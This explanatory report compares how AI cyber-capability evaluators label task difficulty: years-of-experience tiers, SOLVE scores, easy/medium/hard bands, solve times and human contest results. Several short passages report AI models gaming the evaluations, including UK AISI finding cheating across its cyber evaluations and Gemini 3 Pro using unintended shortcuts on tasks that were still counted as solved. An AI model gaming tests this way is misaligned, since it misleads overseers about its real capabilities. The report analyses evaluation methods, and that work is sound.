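GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the easier tasks. UK AISI judged it the strongest model so far on the tasks overall, though its lead was within the margin of error. One other model had done better on single attempts at expert tasks.

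UK AISI had evidently expanded the expert tier from two tasks in December 2024 to roughly 21, since scores of 90.5% and 71.4% over five attempts are what a model would get by solving 19 and 15 tasks out of 21. The expert tasks that no model could solve before April 2025 were therefore not necessarily the same set on which Mythos Preview scored 73% a year later.

### The newest results by tier

UK AISI's most recent results by tier are from July 2026 and cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The institute wanted to know how far these models trailed the best closed models, which users can access only through the developer. It gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

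The strongest open model in the comparison, GLM-5.2, did about as well in all four tiers as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The tiers were useful here because AISI was comparing models with each other. If GLM-5.2 had matched the older models only on the easier tasks, an overall average could have hidden the gap on the harder ones. GLM-5.2 matched them at every level, which gave AISI better grounds for saying that the model was about four months behind on tasks of this kind. This argument would hold even if the tiers did not correspond to years of experience.

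To keep the results comparable with earlier ones, the institute used 70 of the 96 tasks in its full suite:

| Tier | Tasks | Share of the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | 26% |
| Apprentice | 25 | 36% |
| Practitioner | 19 | 27% |
| Expert | 8 | 11% |

An average over all 70 tasks depends mostly on the lower and middle tiers. A model that solved everything except the expert tasks would score 89%, and one that solved only the non-expert and apprentice tasks would score 61%. The expert tier has eight tasks, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points of the tier's score. Using the full suite and 50 million tokens did not change which closed models were the closest match.

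The April results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are still the newest results broken down by tier for the most capable models. Those two models had already reached the limits of what the suite could measure. AISI estimates that six of the suite's tasks would take a human expert more than eight hours, and that the longest would take 12. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

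UK AISI has since relied on other tests for the leading models. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI, published by NIST in July 2026, reports how far the model got in "The Last Ones" and in turning known browser weaknesses into working attacks. It doesn't use expertise tiers. Anthropic describes AISI's work on Claude Opus 5 that same month as cyber range testing. OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra lists only Irregular as an outside tester of cyber capabilities. No post listed on AISI's blog from August through October announces new results by tier.

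As of December 2026, UK AISI's tiers can still show how far behind a weaker model is, but they can no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than those that produced the last expert-tier scores.

### Whether years of experience measure skill at a narrow task

There is a reasonable case for defining tiers by years of experience. Most people have some idea of the difference between a new recruit and someone with a decade in the job, and employers use similar bands in job advertisements. Some hacking skills, such as sensing where an unfamiliar program is likely to contain mistakes, come mainly from practice. The bands are also wide, so a reviewer doesn't have to decide whether a task needs four years or six.

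The tiers also put tasks in order of difficulty for models. o1 did much better on non-expert tasks than on apprentice ones, and GPT-5.5 solved all the easier tasks but only about two thirds of the expert ones in a single attempt. OpenAI's contest-style tiers ordered tasks less well in 2024, when o1 scored the same on collegiate and professional tasks.

The tiers can be in a sensible order even if the years attached to them are wrong. Every score would be the same if UK AISI had called its tiers A, B, C and D. To show that a task needs ten years' experience, someone would have to test people with different amounts of experience and find that those with ten years usually solve it and those with five usually don't. UK AISI has timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks, and it regards these times as a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. Those trials show how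 long an expert needs, but not whether an apprentice would have failed.

Years at work are also a poor guide to a particular skill. Each CTF task tests only a few techniques. Someone who has spent ten years defending company networks may never have attacked a flawed encryption scheme, while a graduate who has spent two years on little else could find such a task routine. The veteran is the better professional, because most jobs require breadth and judgement, but a label based on years would wrongly predict that the veteran would also do better on this task.

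OpenAI reports that in Irregular's tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes performed complex tasks requiring niche knowledge that most expert operators would not have. If most experts lack this knowledge, an operator would not gain it from ten more years in a typical job. Such tasks need a specialist, and the scale has no level for specialists.

How hard a task is for a model can also depend on factors unrelated to years of experience. In the tests with o1, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a practitioner-level task called "trading game" but succeeded only once in ten attempts at "my first pwnie", which the reviewers had rated suitable for a technical non-expert. o1 failed "my first pwnie" every time. A person who could do practitioner-level work would probably solve a task rated for non-experts more often than that.

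One likely reason is that people and models acquire knowledge differently. A person learns about obscure software slowly, from job to job, so a task that depends on it may deserve an expert label. A language model may have been trained on the documentation, which would make the same task easy for it. UK AISI says more generally that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard.

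A model may also get the flag without using the skill the reviewers had in mind. In July 2026, UK AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When a model takes a shortcut through an expert-level task, the label still describes the work the task's author expected a person to do, but the model's success is not evidence that it can do that work.

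## Easy, medium and hard: labels set by the makers of the tasks

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have relied heavily on tasks that their makers graded "easy", "medium" or "hard". Makers know the intended solution, so they can count its steps, see how much code a solver has to read and judge how obscure the weakness is, all without deciding what a student or someone with ten years' experience could do. The grade becomes an expertise tier only when somebody matches it to a kind of person. The maker may do this when defining the scale, or a developer may do it much later when writing up a model's results.

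Many of the tasks came from Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs when it supplied the first of them. The firm has published its grading method.

### Irregular's grading method

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a system for scoring how hard it is to find a weakness in software and turn it into a working attack. The name stands for "Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits". A grader who knows the solution answers a set of questions about the task, and a formula turns the answers into four scores from 0 to 10:

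- Code analysis covers how readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it is open to attack.
- Vulnerability discovery covers how complicated the weakness is and how many different kinds of bug the task contains.
- Exploit development covers how hard the attack is to write and how many techniques it needs.
- Expert knowledge covers what the solver must know about a special field, such as cryptography.

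A second formula combines the four into an overall score that stays close to the highest of them. A task with simple code but a very difficult attack therefore gets a high score, which makes sense for CTF tasks, since a solver who fails at any stage doesn't get the flag. Irregular divides the overall scores into four bands and says who should be able to solve the tasks in each:

| Score | Band | Who could solve it |
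|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0 to 6.9 | Medium | An experienced security researcher |
| 7.0 to 8.9 | Hard | An expert security researcher |
| 9.0 to 10.0 | Expert | Someone with "top security research skills" |

On this scale, "expert" is the name of the top band, but it also describes the person who can solve tasks in the band below. If a report says that a model failed "expert-level" tasks, those tasks could be rated 7 or 9.5.

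Irregular tested SOLVE on 16 tasks from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian contest in which 1,424 teams solved at least one task. SOLVE scores explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each task and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team did so, both measured on a logarithmic scale. These are good results, since the two contest measures explained only 88% of the variation in each other. But 16 tasks is a small sample, and Irregular chose them to span a wide range of difficulty, which makes them easier to rank than tasks within the same difficulty band.

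The contest results support the order of the scores, but they don't show that a newcomer can solve a task that scores 3.9 or that a task scoring 4.0 needs an experienced researcher. Irregular modelled its bands on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and used the same cut-offs. The line between a newcomer and an experienced researcher therefore came from a scale that doesn't measure people's skills. Irregular acknowledges that somebody still needs to compare the scores with how people at different levels of expertise perform.

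The published version also leaves out several kinds of task, including network attack simulations and reverse engineering. For the reverse-engineering tasks from DownUnderCTF, Irregular set the vulnerability discovery score to zero, which sometimes gave odd results. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both used graded tasks of kinds the method didn't cover.

### Google DeepMind's 50 challenges

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used 50 tasks from Pattern Labs' private library. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, wanted tasks that reflected real attacks. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware, and identified the stages that required the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers. They then picked tasks that tested the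 skills needed at those stages, including avoiding detection and moving through a simulated network.

Rodriguez and colleagues write that the grades came from expert judgement and "calibration with public tasks", but they don't name the experts. Pattern Labs built the tasks and had its own grading system, so its staff probably did at least some of the grading. The first model tested was Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, which solved 11 of the 50:

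| Grade | What the grade means | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Checks that the model can follow basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Common weaknesses in new settings, solvable by practitioners with limited experience | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining weaknesses | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several insights and a difficult implementation, challenging even for experienced practitioners | 1 of 12 |

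Only the definitions of easy and hard mention people. The medium grade contains more than half the tasks, but its definition describes only the work involved, so turning a medium score into a statement about human expertise requires guessing who could do that work.

The model's success rate fell with each harder grade, from 100% to 50%, 14% and 8%. The drop from medium to hard is too small to mean much, because one more success on the hard tasks would have raised the score there to 17%, above the medium score.

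The skill a task tested seems to have mattered at least as much as its difficulty grade. The model succeeded 40% of the time at operational security (staying hidden during and after an attack) but only about 6% of the time at exploiting weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the operational security tasks depended less on long runs of perfectly typed commands. The model often failed because of simple syntax errors, which an experienced practitioner would usually notice and fix. It could also issue only 30 commands per task, which probably hurt it most on the longer tasks.

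### "Hard" in the Gemini 3 Pro report

By November 2025, Google was focusing on the 12 hard tasks. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models.

The report describes these tasks as "at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional". Earlier that year, Rodriguez and colleagues had called hard tasks challenging *even* for experienced practitioners, which suggests that many of them would fail. The newer wording suggests that a typical experienced professional would succeed, so it makes the same 11 successes sound less impressive. Google doesn't cite any new test of people that would explain the change.

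Google's scoring is even more generous than OpenAI's pass@12. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each task and needed only one success, so a task it solves on 3% of attempts has about a 90% chance of counting as solved. Google says it raised the number of attempts to detect rare successes.

The budgets differed between models as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200, but Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps in each attempt and was the only one with a web search tool. Google warns that the scores are therefore not strictly comparable.

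On two of the 11 tasks it solved, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut that the builders had not intended. Google's experts read the records and concluded that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them properly. Google counted both tasks as solved, and without them the score would have been nine of 12.

Google had expected these tasks to become too easy for models, so it had worked with the same supplier on 13 new ones. Each new task simulates a whole attack, in which the model may have to explore a network, exploit a weakness, explore further and exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded from this result that the model was still below the company's critical capability level for cyberattacks, although the 11 successes had set off an earlier warning.

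The report describes the new tasks only as harder and more realistic, and does not grade them easy, medium or hard. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 "hard" tasks but scored zero on this higher level, so the "hard" result alone would overstate how close the model came to the top of Google's scale. Google reported only complete attacks, so the model could have got through most stages of every new task and still scored zero.

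Outside testers told Google that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than human testers at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but still had more trouble with hard tasks than easy ones. Such a comparison measures the model against human skill more directly than a difficulty grade does, but only on the tasks that people attempted.

### Anthropic's difficulty bands

Anthropic adopted SOLVE in its system cards. Irregular has said that it was the "expert partners" mentioned in the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that it designed that model's tests. In the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic kept Irregular's four bands but replaced the descriptions of people with rough solving times. Easy tasks take less than an hour and a half, medium tasks up to four hours, and hard tasks much longer than four hours. Anthropic gave no time for the expert band.

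These times come from experts' estimates and some data on human solvers. They refer to one person working alone, so they are easier to interpret than the times of winning teams in a contest. But Anthropic doesn't say how skilled that person is, and a task that takes a specialist an hour could take a newcomer a week.

The card sorts tasks by category as well as difficulty. Claude Opus 4 had 30 attempts at each task, and one success was enough:

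| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 11 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 |
| Binary exploitation | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Network | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | No tasks |
| Total | 23 of 29 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 14 |

Half of the 58 tasks are labelled easy and none are labelled expert. Nine of the 14 hard tasks are cryptography, so a model's score on hard tasks mostly measures its skill at hard cryptography. In reverse engineering, Opus 4 solved the only hard task but neither of the medium ones. With so few tasks, this could be chance, or the labels could be a poor guide to what is difficult for that model.

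Anthropic considered the network tasks among the most important signs of catastrophic risk because they come closest to real operations, but none of the four is rated hard. Opus 4 also attempted three larger simulated networks, developed with Carnegie Mellon University, using software that contained experts' knowledge of how to run an attack. Anthropic did not grade the difficulty of these networks or report exact scores. The difficulty bands therefore provide the least information about network attacks, which were Anthropic's main concern.

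Irregular's and Anthropic's task totals also differ. *From Scripts to Strategy*, Irregular's account of the tests, reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 tasks (65%) and Sonnet 4 solved 25 of 48 (52%). Anthropic's category results add up to the same numbers of solved tasks, but out of 58, which would make the scores 53% and 43%. Irregular's total is probably a mistake, since its score for web tasks also matches the card's. The 58 tasks include public ones from Cybench, of which Anthropic ran 39, so many of the card's "easy" and "hard" labels may describe old competition tasks rather than Irregular's private ones.

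Anthropic's short post on this work in July 2025 referred readers to Irregular's account for details, but neither breaks the results down by difficulty. Irregular mainly describes how the models behaved. In one network task, for example, Opus 4 abandoned the usual approach and found another. Irregular compared this to the way human penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, adapt to what they find. The comparison is about the model's style on a single task, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about the model's general level. Irregular also notes that minor setbacks could still make the models lose track of their plans.

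Later that year, Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* used the word "expert" without a score. It says the model struggled with tasks requiring "expert-level cybersecurity skills" and could not solve most hard tasks. It doesn't say whether "expert-level" refers to the expert band or to the hard tasks that, under SOLVE, an expert could solve. Irregular nonetheless drew a conclusion from these results about how much the model would help a moderately skilled attacker.

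### What replaced Anthropic's CTF tests

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated all of the company's current cyber tests, so they could no longer track progress. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every Cybench task within 30 attempts, but it scored only 66% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known weaknesses in real open-source software from a short description. CyberGym still left room for improvement, so "saturated" fits the CTF tasks better than the whole collection. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 still used the old categories, according to Anthropic's table of contents.

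By the time Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April, it was considering whether to report CTF results at all. Mythos Preview had attempted 35 Cybench tasks ten times each and solved them every time. According to Epoch AI, saturated tests are one reason some people thought GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, even though the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

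Anthropic preferred tests on real software. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83% with one attempt per task. Another test used version 147 of the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had found weaknesses in that version, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had since fixed them. Mythos Preview received 50 groups of crashes and had to turn one into a working attack. Anthropic ran five trials from each starting point. It gave full credit for running code of the model's choice, half credit for partial control of the program and no credit if the model made no progress.

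These levels measure what the model achieved, so nobody has to estimate what kind of person could have done the same, but they can still mislead. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs, so the 250 trials were not 250 different attacks. Anthropic ran a second version without those bugs, and across both versions Mythos Preview used four bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over part of the program, so full credit did not mean that the model could break into an ordinary user's computer.

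Anthropic does not sort its own results in the Mythos Preview card into easy, medium, hard or expert bands. The closest thing to an expertise label is an outside tester's estimate that a simulated corporate network the model had beaten would take an expert more than ten hours.

The 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 continued in this direction. Anthropic named four of its tests in the summary: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Its main claim was that these two models had the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released, which compares them with other Claude models rather than with people. For specialists, such tests are probably an improvement, because taking control of a real browser engine has an obvious meaning. But someone outside the field will learn less from an ExploitBench score than from the word "expert", even if the word was imprecise.

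### Grading whole attacks

Irregular responded to saturation by extending its human scale to longer tests. *Introducing SOLVE+* explains how to grade a scenario, which is an attack with many steps. The new system keeps vulnerability research and exploit development and adds reconnaissance, operational security, social engineering, and planning. Before any model attempts a scenario, its designers split it into steps and rate the skills each step needs, using written descriptions of each rating. Other Irregular staff review the ratings.

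If a step needs n skills with ratings c₁ to cₙ, its score is

ln(e^c₁ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1)).

A step's score depends mostly on its hardest skill, and the other skills raise it a little. For example, two skills that each score 3.0 give the step a score of 3.7. Irregular uses the same formula to combine the steps into a score for the whole scenario, then adds a fifth of the rating for planning.

A scenario made up of many easy steps can therefore be rated medium. Ten steps that each score 3.0 give about 5.3, even before planning is counted. Irregular's worked example is a ten-step scenario based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its hardest step scores 3.4, which the bands place within a newcomer's reach, but the whole scenario scores 5.4, which requires an experienced researcher. This seems reasonable, since keeping a long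 operation going is harder than doing any one part of it.

But the total also depends on how the designers divide the attack. If they split a step that scores 3.0 into two and give each half 3.0, the two score 3.7 together. They would have to lower each half to about 2.4 to leave the total unchanged. The bands therefore depend on one more judgement than they did for single tasks. In an early version, Irregular warned that the combined score "may be misleading" and recommended looking at the scores for individual skills.

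The scale still refers to people, from newcomers to experts, and can go above 10 for scenarios that Irregular thinks would need a team of world-class experts. Irregular also proposes using the scores to estimate uplift, so expertise labels remain part of its method, although Anthropic has moved towards tests without them.

### One supplier for several developers

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* calls the company a trusted partner to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind and UK AISI have also used its work. A shared supplier could make results easier to compare. If it rated the difficulty of everyone's tasks by the same rules, a "hard" task would mean the same thing in each company's report.

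Descriptions of "hard" tasks differ. Irregular says that an expert researcher can solve a hard task. Rodriguez and colleagues call hard tasks challenging even for experienced practitioners, Google puts the same tasks at the level of an experienced professional, and Anthropic says that hard tasks take much longer than four hours. Google's wording for "hard" is closest to Irregular's description of "medium". The companies also counted successes differently, with 75 attempts per task for Gemini 3 Pro and 30 for Claude Opus 4. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard tasks and Opus 4 solved three of 14, but these results don't show how far apart the two models were. For that, both companies would have to run the same tasks with the same tools and number of attempts. Publishing each task's SOLVE score would also help, and would reveal little about its solution.

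An outside grader is more independent than a developer that grades its own tasks. Irregular's scale is older than the models the company now tests, and outsiders can use its published criteria and calculator to grade public tasks themselves.

Irregular builds tasks, grades them, runs tests and publishes accounts of the results in collaboration with the AI developers. It therefore has reasons to keep its clients happy and to present its tasks as difficult and realistic. There is no evidence that either incentive has influenced a grade, but the tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check.

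If Irregular's graders overestimate how much skill a certain kind of task needs, the same error could appear in both Google's and Anthropic's results.

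## How far the tiers agree with each other and with human performance

The main testers define their tiers by different reference points, so a result on one tester's "hard" or "professional" tasks can't be converted into another's "expert" level. The table compares the five schemes. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had moved away from the labels listed for them.

| Tester | Words used | Anchor | Who assigns the label | Definition published? | Tasks per tier published? |
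|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High school, collegiate, professional | A contest's intended entrants, later the skills a task requires | Contest organisers, later an in-house expert | Only a short description | Only for the last set (63 professional) |
| Google DeepMind | Easy, medium, hard | The work involved and, for easy and hard, a practitioner's experience | Unnamed experts | Yes | Yes (8, 28 and 12) |
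| Anthropic | Easy, medium, hard, expert | Rough solving time for one person | Unnamed experts, using Irregular's bands | Yes, except for expert | Yes (29, 15, 14 and none) |
| UK AISI | Technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert | Years of experience | The task's author, then one in-house researcher | Yes, in several versions | Partly in 2024, fully in July 2026 (18, 25, 19 and 8) |
| US AISI and CAISI | None | In 2024, the time of the first human solve | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable |

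The same word can mean different things in different schemes. A task that UK AISI calls "expert" could be only "hard" in Anthropic's results, because Anthropic adopted its bands from Irregular, which classes tasks an expert can solve as "hard".

Readers need to know how many tasks are in a tier to judge how easily chance could change a score. OpenAI left that number out for most of the time it reported a professional tier.

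None of the five testers appears to have published ratings of another's tasks, which would show how their labels relate. The closest comparison comes from a contest whose tasks UK AISI labelled twice.

### One contest under two schemes

In May 2024, AISI tested models on 12 tasks from CSAW, New York University's competition, and described the tasks as university-level. By December, AISI's reviewers had rated each of 15 CSAW tasks on the years-of-experience scale.

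US AISI and UK AISI don't list those 15 tasks, but they mention several tasks by name when discussing o1. Three of the names, "my first pwnie", "rebug 2" and "trading game", match challenges from CSAW's 2023 qualifying round. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes all three and gives the points each was worth at the end of the contest. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) presents a public collection of 200 CSAW tasks that includes the first two but has no task called "trading game".

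| Task | Contest category | Final points | UK AISI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| my first pwnie | Binary exploitation | 25 | Technical non-expert |
| rebug 2 | Reverse engineering | 50 | Apprentice |
| trading game | Miscellaneous | 466 | Practitioner |

The names are distinctive enough that the match is fairly safe. The contest label "university-level" therefore covers both a task for someone with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity and a task for someone with three to ten years in the profession.

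The points suggest that this spread was typical of the contest. Of the 26 challenges that Shao and colleagues used from the qualifying round, 13 were worth less than 100 points, 11 were worth 450 or more, and two were in between. The median team scored 225 points on the 26 challenges, so at least half of the 1,176 teams can't have solved any of the 11 most valuable ones, which included "trading game". Two testers could both truthfully call their tasks university-level but measure very different things, if one picked from the 13 lowest-scoring challenges and the other from the rest.

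It is not entirely clear what the points measure. According to Shao and colleagues, the contest used dynamic scoring, in which a challenge loses value as more teams solve it. *NYU CTF Bench*, which has several of the same authors, instead describes the points as the subjective judgement of the challenge creators. The values seem to be a mixture, since a figure such as 466 probably came from a formula, while 25 and 50 look chosen by hand.

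UK AISI's three ratings are in the same order as the points, but this is weak evidence for the ratings. The reviewers had information about how contestants did on the CSAW tasks, so their ratings were not fully independent of the contest results. With only three tasks, the matching order could also be due to chance.

The label "university-level" also leaves out some of the contest's intended entrants. CTFtime, a directory of hacking competitions, lists CSAW as an entry-level contest for students trying to enter the field, but also for advanced students and for industry professionals who want to practise.

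The double labelling affects how to read UK AISI's first results. In May 2024 the institute found that models struggled with the CSAW tasks, but it didn't say which 12 it had used. The result would be much worse for the models if most of those tasks came from the easier half of a contest like the 2023 round than if most came from the harder half, which many university teams also failed.

### First solve times on Cybench

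When US AISI tested o1 on Cybench, a public collection of 40 competition tasks, it listed each task with its first solve time instead of an expertise tier. First solve time is how long into the competition the first human team solved the task. The times range from two minutes for the reverse-engineering task "LootStash" to 1,494 minutes, almost 25 hours, for the cryptography task "robust-cbc".

US AISI and UK AISI describe all four contests that supplied Cybench's tasks as professional-level. A tester who labelled tasks by contest would put all 40 in one professional tier, although teams solved 12 of them within 20 minutes.

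The solve times are a good guide to which tasks o1 could do. Grouping the 40 tasks by first solve time gives these results:

| First human solve | Tasks | Solved by o1 at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 minutes | 12 | 12 |
| 29 to 75 minutes | 12 | 6 |
| 78 to 1,494 minutes | 16 | 0 |

The boundaries in this table are based on the results, which makes the pattern look a little neater than it is. Even so, none of the five models that US AISI tested solved any task that took the fastest team longer than 75 minutes. Models did not always do better on the tasks that the fastest team solved sooner. o1 solved "Delulu", which took the fastest team 75 minutes, in all ten attempts, but solved "MissingBits", which took nine minutes, in only three.

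US AISI called the measure noisy, and there are several reasons for this:

- The clock starts when the competition opens, not when a team opens the task. If the best teams begin elsewhere, or go to bed, the task looks harder. Nobody is likely to have worked on "robust-cbc" for 25 hours without a break.
- Team sizes differ between contests, and a larger team can work on more tasks at once.
- For one of the four contests, the time comes from the top eight teams only, so an earlier solve by another team would not count.
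- The fastest time depends on how many teams enter, even if the teams are no better.

The number of teams could greatly affect the fastest solve time. Suppose that teams' times on a task follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, with an average of ten hours. The expected fastest time is then ten hours divided by the number of teams, which is six minutes with 100 teams and 75 minutes with eight. Real teams differ in skill, and a contest's top eight are faster than average, so the distortion in Cybench should be smaller. But a "six-minute task" in a large contest may still take a typical team all day.

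This is also why first solve times can't be used to place Cybench tasks in Anthropic's difficulty bands. Those bands are based on how long one person would need, up to an hour and a half for easy tasks and up to four hours for medium ones. On first solve times alone, 27 of the 40 tasks would be easy, seven medium and at most six hard. One person would usually need longer than the fastest team, so many of the 27 probably belong in a higher band.

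US AISI suggested collecting more human results under controlled conditions. In such a trial, each person would start a timer when they opened the task and work alone with known tools. The testers would record the failures as well as the fastest success.

### Timing experts

UK AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its tasks. It relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and warned in its May 2026 post on the pace of progress that these could be too high or too low. The measured times also depend on which experts took part.

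The evidence is most limited for the hardest tasks, as AISI has few human results for its six longest ones, which matter most for judging the strongest models. Such results are hard to collect, since timing ten experts on a 12-hour task would take 120 hours of skilled work.

AISI uses how long tasks take experts to describe models without mentioning a tier. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled AISI's and the model had 2.5 million tokens for each. This is harder to quote than "apprentice-level", but it includes the model's reliability and token limit, and others can check the 16-minute figure by timing more people.

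AISI's post doesn't break the times down by tier, so readers can't use them to check what the tiers measure. If experts took much longer on expert-tier tasks than on apprentice-tier ones, that would be some evidence that the tiers measure difficulty. If the times overlapped heavily, the tiers might instead reflect how obscure the required knowledge is, because a person who has it may finish quickly.

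### Whether people at each level can solve the tasks

The most direct test of a tier would be to have people at every level attempt the testers' tasks without AI help. No published study appears to have done this for any of the tasks.

The closest study is *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, which followed 41 people through a 24-hour university contest with 17 new tasks. The participants rated their own knowledge of the subjects that such contests cover, and the researchers sorted them into four groups: 12 with no expertise, ten novices, 16 intermediate participants and three experts. The contest also graded its tasks easy, medium or hard.

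The study was not designed to test tiers, however. Participants could use an AI assistant throughout, and all but seven were undergraduates. An "expert" was someone who rated their own skill highly, rather than someone with ten years in the profession, as in UK AISI's tiers. Some participants also competed in teams, so the researchers had to work out individual scores.

The results still give a reason to be careful about basing tiers on experience. Eight of the ten highest-scoring participants had attended no more than two earlier contests, and four of them had attended none. All but one of the high scorers rated their knowledge as at least intermediate. On one three-person team, the member with the highest self-rated knowledge earned 60% of the team's points after attending only one previous contest. Self-rated knowledge predicted success better than time spent competing did. Attending contests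 differs from working in security, but a label defined by years of experience depends on a similar link between time and skill.

Skill with AI also affected the results. Among participants who rated themselves low on both security and AI, 85% solved one task or none. Among those who rated themselves low on security but high on AI, 91% solved more than one. A tier that describes what a person can do alone may therefore be a poor guide to what the same person can do with a model. A future test would have to control which tools people use.

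*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a much smaller test. Its main subject was a systems engineer with no hacking experience, who comes close to UK AISI's definition of a technical non-expert. Using a set of AI tools for security work, this person solved four of five competition tasks. Only one of the four entrants in the comparison had solved the fifth. One person's result can't establish what non-experts in general can do, and it doesn't show which tasks belong in the non-expert tier because there was no comparable attempt without AI.

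#### Different difficulties for people and models

The contest study also ran 12 AI agents on the same 17 tasks, pairing each of four scaffolds with each of three Claude models. The best agent would have placed second among the human teams. A task's difficulty for people did not always match its difficulty for agents. Agents did best in cryptography and outperformed people in every category except reverse engineering.

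UK AISI's results from May 2024 were nearly the opposite, with cryptography the hardest category for models. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks, models and scaffolds were all different. But they suggest that the order of difficulty for models can change within two years, while a task's expertise tier stays the same. A tier might therefore match how difficult a task is for models in one year and not in another, even if it was always accurate for people.

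#### Agreement between raters

When people assign the labels, it also matters whether two qualified people would choose the same one. There appears to be no published measurement of this for the tiers in the table. UK AISI's procedure alone would not produce one, because a single researcher adjusts the ratings that task authors propose instead of rating the tasks independently.

The institute has measured agreement in other work. In the same post that contained its first CSAW results, AISI reported how consistently people graded models' answers to chemistry and biology questions. It used Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

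κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The human graders reached 0.8, and an automatic grader reached 0.52 when compared with people. Correcting for chance would matter for cyber tasks too, because if most tasks in a collection are at the two lowest levels, as UK AISI's were in 2024, two careless raters would often agree just by choosing those levels.

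Measuring agreement on the cyber tiers would take less work than timing people. Several specialists could independently rate the same 50 tasks. Low agreement would show that a model's tier score depended on who had rated the tasks. High agreement would be less informative, because the ratings could still be wrong if the specialists shared a mistaken idea of what an apprentice can do.

### Claude in competitions for people

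Another way to compare a model with people is to enter it in a contest. Anthropic entered Claude in seven security competitions between February and June 2025. Two were defensive contests for college teams, in which Claude had to protect a network from live attackers. It came tenth of 28 in a qualifying round and sixth of nine in the regional contest. The other five included student, open and invitation-only events:

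| Competition | Field | Claude's result | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | Aimed at high-school students, 10,460 teams | 297th | 32 of 41 |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human | Open, 161 teams including 8 AI teams | 30th | 19 of 20 |
| PlaidCTF | Open and very difficult | No solves | 0 |
| DEF CON qualifier | Leading experts | No solves | 0 |
| Airbnb | Invited technology companies, about 180 teams | 39th | 15 of 30 |

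The order of Claude's results broadly supports the contest labels. Claude did best in the school contest and failed completely in the two that attract the strongest teams. But these results are from models of early and mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable.

A contest placing shows how a model compares with human competitors, which a tier score does not. At picoCTF, Claude solved 78% of the tasks and placed above about 97% of the teams. Reporting only "78% at high-school level" would wrongly suggest that the model still struggled with about a fifth of what a school pupil can do. According to Anthropic, the contest's tasks range from beginner to expert level, which explains how Claude could miss nine of them and still beat nearly every team.

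Human results also help in interpreting a model's failures. Claude solved no tasks at PlaidCTF, but neither did about 70% of the teams that entered. At HackTheBox, the only task Claude missed was the one that the fewest human teams solved (about 14%). Without these human results, a score of zero on "professional" tasks might make a model look worse than any professional.

Live contests also use new tasks, so a model can't have seen the solutions in training.

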